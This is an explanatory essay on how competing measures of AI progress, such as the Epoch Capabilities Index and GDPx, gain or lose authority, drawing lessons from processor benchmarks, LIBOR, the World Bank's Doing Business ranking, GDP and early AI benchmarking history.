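# How competing measures of AI progress win or lose authority

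## What it means for a measure to have authority

People use measures of AI progress to judge how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and how much risk they carry. Nobody can observe a model's general ability directly, so researchers, companies, investors and governments rely on indicators, which are numbers or ranks that stand in for it. The most familiar indicators are test scores. Others come from user votes, expert surveys, prediction markets, counts of the computing operations used in training, and companies' own reports. Indicators often disagree, and only a few of them have authority. A measure has authority when people can settle a dispute, make a decision or trigger a rule by citing it, without repeating the measurement.

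In November 2026 several measures gave conflicting results for the same two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) into one scale of general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record ECI score of 174 for Fable, and Astra roughly equalled it the same month. Epoch's staff also graded both models, and four others, by hand on tasks from their own work, using the percentage of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees, and that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong,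 Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested earlier models this way, explained that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over, and that 65% is still a failed task.

Other organisations ranked the pair differently again. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had Fable slightly ahead on its own index. The research firm SemiAnalysis had Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose these fields because they expect frontier models to matter most there. An employer choosing between the two models, or an official wondering whether either needs closer scrutiny, therefore has to decide whose results to rely on. They can't decide on accuracy alone, because each organisation may be accurately measuring something slightly different.

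### The signs of authority

A measure's authority depends on the people who use it, and it shows in how they use it. One sign is that competitors cite a measure that none of them owns. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra included Artificial Analysis's index and plotted Anthropic's models beside OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observed that OpenAI had picked the charts to flatter its models. That is true of most launches, but a company that wants to look good on somebody else's index accepts that the index matters. Another sign is that writers stop explaining the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, wrote that Astra "matches Fable on the ECI" without saying what the ECI was.

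Money and honours can depend on a measure too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, adopted shared tests to judge the projects it funded. It also recounts that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein-structure models that had far outperformed every earlier method in a long-running prediction contest. A law or a company's safety policy may go further and write a measure into a rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

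A subtler sign of a measure's authority is how critics argue about it. Fable led Artificial Analysis's index only at its most expensive setting, and Mowshowitz pointed out that at a more reasonable one the leading models tied at 62. He was objecting to how the test was run, and took for granted that it was worth running. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* challenges the ECI itself. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. If enough people came to accept that objection, the ECI would lose authority however carefully Epoch computed it.

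Few users could repeat the measurement themselves, and some rely on a third party to check it. Epoch has taken on this role as well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported one batch of reviews in which Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

### Numbers in place of trust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that much of the demand for quantification came from politics. A more familiar explanation for why people defer to numbers is that quantification worked in the natural sciences and other fields copied it. In Porter's account, unelected officials whom outsiders suspect of favouritism can defend a decision by showing that they followed a rule of calculation.

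Porter's best-known American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, harbours and canals. Cost-benefit analysis compares the total expected gains from such a project with its cost. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures because they came from the Corps, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. Around 1940, powerful utility companies and railroads that stood to lose business began to contest the figures. Rival federal agencies calculated costs and benefits in their own ways, and in 1950 a committee of these agencies issued common rules. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes cost-benefit analysis as a practical technique that engineers used before economists took it up, and that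 suited officials whose political position was constrained.

So strict rules can be a sign of weakness. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that there is power in being allowed to deviate from the rules, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do it. British regulators had more of that credibility. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts their informal, private understandings with the open, quantitative and adversarial American style, and notes that the British approach had its own failures, including the "mad cow" epidemic.

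Epoch has published the method behind its index, so a sceptic can check the arithmetic. To accept the hand grades, a reader has to trust the judgement of Epoch's staff about whether a chart is cluttered or a research plan is sensible. If Porter is right, people with no particular reason to trust Epoch should accept the index more readily, even if the hand grades are closer to what an employer wants to know.

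### How people respond to being measured

A number with authority changes the behaviour of those it describes. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. A school's rank depended partly on the admission-test scores of its new students, so schools moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high scores. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the formula left out. Even deans who thought the ranking was nonsense did these things, because applicants and employers read it. Espeland and Sauder call this effect reactivity, and it can occur without cheating and without anyone at the school believing in the number.

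The economist Charles Goodhart had described a related problem in 1975, while advising the Bank of England. British officials had found a stable statistical relation among the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. The relation broke down once they based policy on it. In its general form, Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its informative value once people are rewarded for changing it.

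Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a similar law in 1976 from studying social programmes. One of his examples was a school project in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the questions on the test. Campbell's law adds to Goodhart's the claim that pressure on an indicator also corrupts the process it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, the scores stopped being informative and the pupils also lost teaching time.

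Some loss of information occurs with no manipulation at all. Suppose that a model's score M is its true ability G plus an independent error e, both normally distributed around zero. Among models with a given score, average true ability is then

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

If ability and error vary equally, a model that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points above it in ability. Whoever picks the top scorer is therefore partly picking luck. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and distinguished it from the adversarial variant, in which somebody games the indicator on purpose. More of the same testing reduces the effect of luck but does little against a determined adversary.

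### What a score can support

A measure can also be poor before anyone relies on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In an intelligence test, for example, a job applicant continues a series of number sequences, and an employer treats the number of correct answers as a measure of general cognitive ability and hires accordingly. To infer cognitive ability from performance on sequences, the employer must assume that people who do well on them also reason well elsewhere, and the hiring decision requires a further assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who use this example, express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, which need evidence of their own.

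They apply it to MNIST, a benchmark in which a program identifies handwritten digits. The error rate is an average over n test images,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer for image i, yᵢ is the correct digit, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Three assumptions are enough to infer that the program will do about as well on new digits: nobody used the test images to build it, the images are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000. None of this licenses the conclusion that the program can read a doctor's prescription, let alone that it can see.

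A test requires fewer assumptions when it resembles the thing of interest. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Drawing conclusions about the wider labour market from these results still requires support, but it is a smaller leap than predicting job performance from a multiple-choice exam.

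### How training can spoil a test, and what else can go wrong

Language models learn in two main stages, and each can undermine a test. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers compute the average error, −(1/N) Σ log p(actual token), on text held out from training and call it the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and a grader (a person, a program that checks answers or another model) scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

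A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the pretraining text, which breaks the assumption that the test is independent of the model. Reinforcement learning can also undermine that independence, because a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a popular test without using the test itself. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school teaching to the SAT.

A benchmark with no other faults can still become saturated, which means the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says this usually takes one to three years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for an earlier model, listed 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and described such results as the limit of what these tests could measure.

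EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, had recorded both scores for the same model. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and the higher one came from a different connection. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score. Quoting the more flattering of two published scores is ordinary marketing. It is less serious than capture, in which those whom a measure describes control it or strongly influence it, for instance by choosing its tasks. Anthropic has this kind of control over its in-house version of the ECI, since a reference page on *Epoch AI* says that the company adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, but Epoch still controls the public index.

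An indicator is displaced when its users start citing and acting on a different one. Saturation often prompts the switch. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Samuel Albanie, who wrote "arc-agi-3 is dead" after GPT-6.2 Astra's results and hailed the test's successor in the next line. But some people still use MNIST even though it is saturated, and a test with plenty of room for higher scores can lose all its users to a rival they find more relevant.

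### Guides and certificates

Much of the disagreement over benchmarks arises because people use the same score for different purposes. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo separates a score that guides research from one that certifies a product as ready. The first must correctly show which changes are improvements, while the second must accurately measure how good the product is. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who in 1967 called evaluation during development formative and evaluation of the finished product summative.

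Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, which shows that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when its scores overstate their accuracy on new data. Recht's team built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of image classification, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the models kept almost exactly the same order. The old test was therefore good enough for choosing the better of two models, but not for promising customers an error rate. Koyejo cautions that the order survived only one kind of stress, a harder sample of the same task, and that it can fail when some developers train towards a test more than others do.

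A mistake also harms different people in each case. A research team that misreads a guide wastes its own training run, but a faulty certificate that lets an unready system through harms users who had no part in the measurement. A company can at least run a pilot before it commits, whereas a regulator often has to decide beforehand on public evidence, while the companies it regulates optimise to meet whatever threshold the rule sets. A number that earned its authority as a guide can easily end up in a rule, even though its success in research doesn't show that it is fit for that use.

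The distinction resolves half of the disagreement at Epoch. The ECI compares models with one another, so a record score is compatible with the finding that no model met the standard for employees. The 17-point gap is harder to explain because it is also a comparison. It may be partly due to the overall score averaging over differences. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra topped the index at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by three points on software engineering. Two models can have the same overall score and still differ widely on a particular kind of work. The hand grades also come from a small set of tasks (eleven in the October round) at a single employer, and another office might see a different gap.

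### The measures in competition

Eight families of measures compete for authority on questions of AI progress and risk. They differ in what they count and who counts it.

| Family | What the number records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single tests | Share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves | FrontierMath |
| User votes | How often people prefer one model's answer to another's | Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena |
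| Task length | Human working time of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate | The 50% time horizon of the evaluation group METR |
| Combined indices | One score per model, from its results on many tests | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Expert surveys | What researchers expect, and when | AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers |
| Forecasts | Probabilities from forecasting tournaments and prediction markets | Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus |
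| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations used to train a model | The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 |
| Companies' own reports | A developer's figures or judgements about its own models | OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model |

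## Four indicators outside AI that were replaced, abandoned or kept

These eight families began competing only recently, and nobody knows which of them will still have authority in twenty years. Some indicators outside AI have longer records. Computer makers replaced their processor speed ratings in 1989 and have kept replacing them since. Regulators forced LIBOR, an interest rate, out of use. The World Bank cancelled its Doing Business ranking, and gross domestic product (GDP) has kept its authority through some ninety years of criticism.

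### Processor speed: from MIPS to SPEC

In the 1980s, workstation manufacturers advertised speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. But processors of different designs do different amounts of work per instruction, and Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* likens comparing their instruction counts to comparing Latin and Greek. The industry then switched to VAX MIPS, a machine's speed relative to the VAX 11/780, an older minicomputer treated as a 1-MIPS machine. Relative speed depends on which program both machines run, and the usual choice became Dhrystone, a program of about 300 lines that Reinhold Weicker wrote in 1984 to imitate a typical mix of operations. Buyers and the trade press compared machines by these ratings, and companies spent large sums based on them.

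Compilers, the software that translates a program into a processor's own instructions, could raise a machine's Dhrystone score without any change to the hardware. In *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited*, Barber gives an example from his own compiler company. Manufacturers calculated a MIPS rating by dividing their machine's Dhrystone iterations per second by 1,757, the result for a VAX. On one system, code from the company's compiler took 680 instructions per iteration with basic optimisation and 297 with every optimisation turned on. If instructions take about equal time, the rating rises by a factor of 680/297, or 2.3. Dhrystone reads no input, so a perfect compiler could compute the answer in advance and leave the processor nothing to do. A second version of Dhrystone blocked some of these shortcuts. According to Slater (1992), in *The Trouble with Benchmarks*, major companies were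 still quoting the first version more than five years later because it gave higher numbers.

The manufacturers themselves had the power to agree on something better. In 1988 Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems and Sun founded what became the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), together with a trade newspaper. One founder, John Mashey, recalls in SPEC's thirtieth-anniversary history that performance engineers were sick of "dumb benchmarks". The first suite came out in October 1989 and contained ten programs, most of them real applications such as a C compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program i, the tester divided the VAX's running time by the new machine's to get a ratio rᵢ. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten:

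SPECmark = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10).

One of the ten, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that 99% of its running time went on a single line of code. SPEC had included it to exercise the memory system. Its data did not fit in the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data, so the processor spent most of its time waiting for slower memory. The software firm Kuck & Associates then sold a tool, KAP, that rewrote such programs before compilation so that the processor worked through the matrices in blocks small enough for the cache. On one IBM workstation, a compiler using this technique made matrix300 run more than nine times faster and had essentially no effect on eight of the other programs. A geometric mean dampens such an outlier, but a ninefold gain on one program in ten still multiplies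 the SPECmark by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25. It multiplies the average for the six floating-point programs, which tested calculation with fractional numbers, by 9^(1/6), or about 1.44.

Not everyone called this cheating. Barber argued that blocking made a wide class of real numerical problems practical on workstations for the first time. He thought people were upset because they had mistaken the SPECmark for a property of the machine alone, when it had always depended on the compiler too. Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, agreed that the technique was legitimate but faulted the score because matrix300 carried so much weight that the SPECmark exaggerated how much blocking would help ordinary programs. Case's objection is the one that matters to a buyer, because a customer whose programs multiply no matrices would have paid for a 25% improvement without getting it.

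SPEC dropped matrix300 in January 1992, when it doubled the suite to twenty programs. Its members also voted to stop combining integer and floating-point results into a single number, the SPECmark, even though it was popular. The floating-point score of IBM's best system fell from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one. Slater noted that IBM kept featuring the old composite in its press releases, while Sun, which had gained less from matrix300, quoted only the new scores.

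SPEC now retires its suites on purpose. Weicker, who had written Dhrystone, was by 1995 vice chairman of SPEC's steering committee for these benchmarks. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, described how a second program, eqntott, became obsolete. It spent about 80% of its time in one small routine, and compiler writers found ways to speed up that routine that helped few other programs. An outsider could rarely prove that an optimisation targeted the benchmark, because the same trick might be generally useful. SPEC's members disagreed about whether to rule on individual cases, but they agreed that changing the programs from time to time reduces the reward for special tricks. Reilly (1995), in *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, called this the "moving target" argument and added that new suites were needed because some programs had begun to finish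 in under a minute, so small timing errors distorted the results.

Retiring a benchmark also requires a timetable, because manufacturers that scored well on the old version would like to keep quoting their results. SPEC (2026) announced its CPU 2026 suite on 5 May 2026, after a committee that included AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia had considered more than 70 candidate applications. Under the transition rules in SPEC's overview of the suite, anyone submitting a CPU 2017 result more than three months after the announcement also had to submit a CPU 2026 result. After six months SPEC would accept no more CPU 2017 results, and it retired the old suite on 17 November. Manufacturers may still publish CPU 2017 scores elsewhere if they disclose the retirement. SPEC used the same two steps in 2000, when the paired results were meant to fill the new suite's database, according to its notice from that year.

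The system still has gaps. SPEC's suites date from 1989, 1992, 1995, 1999, 2006, 2017 and 2026, so SPEC now replaces them less often than it did in the 1990s. In 2024, when CPU 2017 was almost seven years old, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one program's code and data. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reproduces the warning that SPEC attached to the affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* gives their number. SPEC made the ruling even though Intel sits on the committee that chooses the programs.

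### LIBOR: from estimates to transactions

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Every working morning, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow, for several currencies and lengths of loan. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. Lenders and traders worldwide used the result in mortgages, company loans, bonds and derivatives. A committee convened by the US Federal Reserve estimated that, at the end of 2020, the US dollar rate alone was used in contracts worth about $223 trillion.

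The submissions were estimates by banks that held many of those contracts. Suppose sixteen banks submit and the middle eight figures are averaged. If one of those eight banks changes its figure by 0.08 percentage points and stays in the middle group, LIBOR moves by 0.08/8 = 0.01 percentage points. On contracts worth $10 billion, that is $1 million a year. Traders asked the colleagues who made the submissions for favourable figures. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some banks also submitted low rates because a high one would have suggested that other banks thought them unsafe. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay about $450 million to settle American and British investigations, and other banks later paid more.

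British authorities tried to repair LIBOR before they gave up on it. They brought it under regulation in 2013, and a new administrator, ICE Benchmark Administration, took over in 2014. But banks had largely stopped making the kind of loans to one another that LIBOR described, and the repairs couldn't bring that market back. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in July 2017 that for one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only fifteen transactions in 2016, although they submitted a rate for it every day. Even honest bankers had almost nothing to base their rates on, and nobody could check whether a submitted rate was honest.

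Regulators held the decisive power, because by then the banks wanted to leave the panels and the FCA could compel them to stay. Bailey announced that the FCA would stop compelling them after 2021, as Financier Worldwide's *Easing transition* recounts. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve's committee had chosen the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) as the successor for dollar contracts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published SOFR since April 2018. It collects data on actual overnight loans of cash against US government bonds, orders the loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total dollar volume. A trader who wants to move SOFR has to trade very large sums at a bad price. In Porter's terms, a rule of calculation replaced the bankers' judgement after outsiders had stopped trusting it.

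SOFR also measures something different from LIBOR. LIBOR included compensation for the risk that a bank might fail and covered loans of up to a year. SOFR is an overnight rate on loans backed by very safe collateral, so it is normally lower, and regulators and lawyers had to add a fixed amount to it when they converted old contracts. Regulators accepted a reliable measure of a related quantity because nobody could reliably measure the original one. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2023), which coordinates regulators across countries, said rates needed to reflect "deep, credible, and liquid underlying markets".

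The transition took years even with regulators' full support. The authorities confirmed the end dates in March 2021. Richards (2023), in *Cessation of panel bank US dollar LIBOR*, reports that submissions for 24 of the 35 combinations of currency and loan length stopped at the end of 2021. The last panel, for dollars, ended on 30 June 2023, eleven years after the Barclays settlement. Many contracts still named LIBOR and specified no workable alternative. Mondaq's *The End of the Road for USD LIBOR* explains that Congress had passed a law to substitute a SOFR-based rate in such contracts under US law. For other contracts, the FCA required the administrator to publish a "synthetic" dollar LIBOR until the end of September 2024, using SOFR-based figures plus a fixed addition in place of submissions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA announces cessation of the US dollar LIBOR panel* (2023) notes that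 these rates were permanently unrepresentative of the market they once described. Some borrowers still paid interest based on them for fifteen months because their contracts named LIBOR.

### Doing Business: a ranking its owner cancelled

In 2003 the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, began publishing *Doing Business*, a report comparing how regulation affected small and medium-sized firms. Staff sent questionnaires to local lawyers, accountants and officials about standard situations, such as registering a company of a given size in the country's largest business city. They converted the answers on procedures, delays, costs and legal protections into scores, and ranked up to 190 economies by their average score. The World Bank (2021) describes its research as a tool for policymakers, companies, academics and journalists. India's government aimed to reach the top 50,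 and other countries created special offices to raise their rank, much as law schools had reorganised to improve theirs.

The Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) recalls years of criticism of the methods of the Bank's report from campaigners and academics. Many objected that it rewarded deregulation regardless of what the regulations were for. The criticism did little visible harm to the overall ranking, which the Bank kept even after an independent panel it had appointed recommended dropping it in 2013.

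In June 2020, staff then reported irregularities in the data of the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to the World Bank's archive page, management paused the next edition and began a series of reviews and audits. Corrections published that December moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose investigators reviewed about 80,000 documents. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, they found that the office of Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, had pressed staff to change the method in ways that would raise China's score. They also found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressed for changes to China's data while the Bank was seeking member countries' support, including China's, for a capital increase. Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary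 Fund, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in the job after its own review. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, and LSE's *World Bank business rankings* notes their strong criticism of Simeon Djankov, one of the project's three founders.

The ranked countries influenced the ranking through the senior management of the organisation that produced it, because they were also its shareholders. This was an unusual kind of capture, since the countries didn't choose the questions or supply false answers.

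Only the Bank could end the ranking. Management discontinued *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the same day the board released the investigators' report and fifteen months after the first internal complaint. The Bank had no replacement ready. *Business Ready*, or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies, with more to follow. It scores the regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the two work in practice. It adds surveys of firms to the experts' questionnaires and publishes the underlying answers so that outsiders can recompute the scores. It gives no overall ranking. Governments had more reason to lobby over the ranking than over any other figure, but the ranking was probably also what made ministers and newspapers pay attention.

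### GDP: criticised, supplemented and kept

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Statisticians can calculate it from spending,

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is household consumption, I investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. They can also add up incomes, or the value that each industry adds to its materials, and the three totals should agree. National statistical offices collect the data from surveys, tax records and customs returns, under an international rulebook called the System of National Accounts. Finance ministries, central banks and lenders all use the result.

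People have objected to treating GDP as a measure of well-being since modern national accounts began. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official American estimates, warned the US Senate in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from its income. GDP leaves out unpaid care and housework, counts the felling of a forest as output without deducting the lost trees, and doesn't show who receives the income. A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi set out many of these objections for the French government in 2009.

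GDP can also mismeasure output. Ireland reported growth of 26% for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there on paper. Nigeria's estimate rose by 89% in 2014 when its statisticians updated their information on which industries existed. Governments also have a stake in ratios that involve GDP. In October 2009 Greece revised its expected deficit for that year from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, after years of unreliable reports to the European Union.

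The best-known rival is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme introduced in 1990. It combines a health index H based on life expectancy, an education index E based on years of schooling, and an income index Y:

HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3), with Y = (ln y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100),

where y is national income per person in dollars adjusted for local prices. Because of the logarithm, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. The HDI has changed how people talk about development without displacing GDP, and one of its three ingredients, gross national income, is itself a close relative of GDP.

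No single body can cancel GDP as the World Bank cancelled its ranking. The UN Statistical Commission maintains the rulebook for calculating it, but about two hundred countries apply that rulebook, and each would have to be persuaded separately. Other rules also depend on GDP. EU treaties set reference limits of 3% of GDP for government deficits and 60% for debt, and NATO members set their defence spending targets as shares of GDP. In response to Greece, the EU gave its own statistical office more power to inspect national accounts and kept the ratios. Statisticians have repeatedly revised GDP without renaming it. The latest rulebook, from 2025, treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production when calculating net output. Ireland's statisticians added an adjusted income measure for domestic use and continued to publish GDP.

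These defences are stronger because the critics disagree about a replacement. Some want to include housework, others to deduct environmental damage or to measure health and happiness directly. Anyone who combines such measures into a single index has to decide how much a year of schooling is worth in years of life, whereas most of GDP's weights come from market prices. GDP also works tolerably well for narrower questions, such as whether tax receipts will fall next quarter, where life expectancy is of little help to a finance minister.

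### Explanations to test on AI

The table treats Dhrystone and the SPEC suites separately, because the same manufacturers supplied the results for both.

| Indicator | Who supplied the data | Who owned the measure | Was a successor ready? | What depended on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhrystone MIPS | Manufacturers | Nobody | Yes, from 1989 | Purchases and advertising | Replaced gradually; still in use in 1992 |
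| SPEC CPU suites | Manufacturers, under published rules | A consortium of manufacturers and others | Yes, by design | Purchases and advertising | Replaced on schedule; about six months in 2026 |
| LIBOR | Panel banks, by estimate | A bankers' association, later ICE under FCA supervision | SOFR, chosen in 2017 | About $223 trillion of dollar contracts | Ended in 2023, eleven years after the Barclays settlement |
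| Doing Business | Local experts and World Bank staff | World Bank | No | Government targets, few contracts | Ended in fifteen months; successor three years later |
| GDP | National statistical offices | No single owner | Rivals, but none for the same uses | Fiscal limits, spending targets, debt ratios | Kept and revised |

Whether outsiders could check the figures separates the failed indicators from the others better than whether interested parties supplied the data. Interested parties supplied it in nearly every row, including GDP's. Anyone with a SPEC licence can compile the same programs on the same machine, but no outsider could check a banker's guess about a loan that never took place. If this explanation also applies to AI, a test score that others can reproduce should be more likely to keep its authority despite its developer's self-interest than a company's private estimate of how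 much its models speed up its own research.

Ownership seems to determine how fast a measure can change. A single owner can repair or cancel a measure within months, which helps when the fault is technical but is dangerous when the owner is under pressure. SPEC puts rivals on one committee, where each has a reason to object to the others' tricks. Some AI benchmarks likewise belong to one company or research group, and others to consortia. An indicator without an owner, such as Dhrystone in practice or the count of operations used in training, loses authority only as people stop quoting it.

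*Doing Business* ended without a ready successor, which left three years with no comparable measure. SPEC and the Federal Reserve's committee arranged replacements before setting deadlines. Even then, being better was not enough for a new measure to displace the old one. Manufacturers kept quoting their old SPEC scores for as long as those were higher, until SPEC made rules about the practice. AI companies choose which scores to put in a launch announcement, so they are likely to keep quoting old tests in the same way when nobody sets a date for retiring them.

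Dependence on an indicator slows its replacement more than it prevents it. Far more contracts relied on LIBOR than on *Doing Business*, and LIBOR eventually ended too, though it took far longer. For AI, this suggests that once a number is in a law, officials will still be patching it long after researchers have switched to another.

These four cases can't establish any of the explanations as a rule, because they were chosen for their already known outcomes. With four explanations and so few outcomes, some combination was bound to fit. Only GDP survived, so anything unique to it looks like a cause of survival. The explanations are also hard to separate, since a consortium that owns a test is the body most likely to prepare its successor. Scandal could also explain why LIBOR and *Doing Business* ended. LIBOR might have lasted decades longer if nobody had found the messages between traders and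 submitters, as might *Doing Business* if World Bank staff had kept quiet.

AI benchmarks can also saturate, unlike most of these indicators, including interest rates and GDP. SPEC came closest to saturating when its programs began to finish too quickly to time, but it could fix that by giving the programs more work. A mathematics test that models have solved needs harder problems.

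## How shared tests came to define AI progress and how fast they wear out

AI researchers needed common tests a generation before processor makers founded SPEC. Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to build machines that could read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whether a high score came from a good method or neat handwriting.

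W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and converted the 1,800 characters into punched cards. They then used the characters to test a method whose inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4% accuracy, and it reached 19.6%, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024). The new handwriting may have been harder to read, but the gap showed that a laboratory's results on its own data were a poor guide to how a method would perform on other data.

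Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that it was incomplete and only a temporary standard, but other laboratories adopted it because it was available. Bledsoe later trained his method on data from 40 of the writers and tested it on data from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded separation of training data from test data, a practice nearly every benchmark now relies on.

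### What shared tests replaced

Before shared tests became common, people judged AI research mainly by demonstrations, theoretical arguments and expert opinion. In 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many connections). The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't compute certain simple functions, and many researchers took the proof as evidence against neural networks in general. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's research council and found little promise in it, and British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

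Demonstrations, theorems and expert opinions can all mislead, because people who give a demonstration choose the examples, a theorem may apply only to a simplified machine, and an eminent expert may be wrong. Yet an influential expert's opinion could do great damage. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing people who worked on speech recognition to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on the culture of benchmarking, describes how the letter discouraged funders and left the field in a weak position.

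DARPA had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s, often without asking for a timetable. When it returned to the field in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne imposed what people later called the Common Task Framework. DARPA defined a task in detail and gave every laboratory the same data, and the US standards agency, now called NIST, ran the tests. For speech recognition the usual score was the word error rate,

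WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the speaker actually said. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, count TIMIT, a collection of recorded American speech from this period, among the oldest benchmark datasets.

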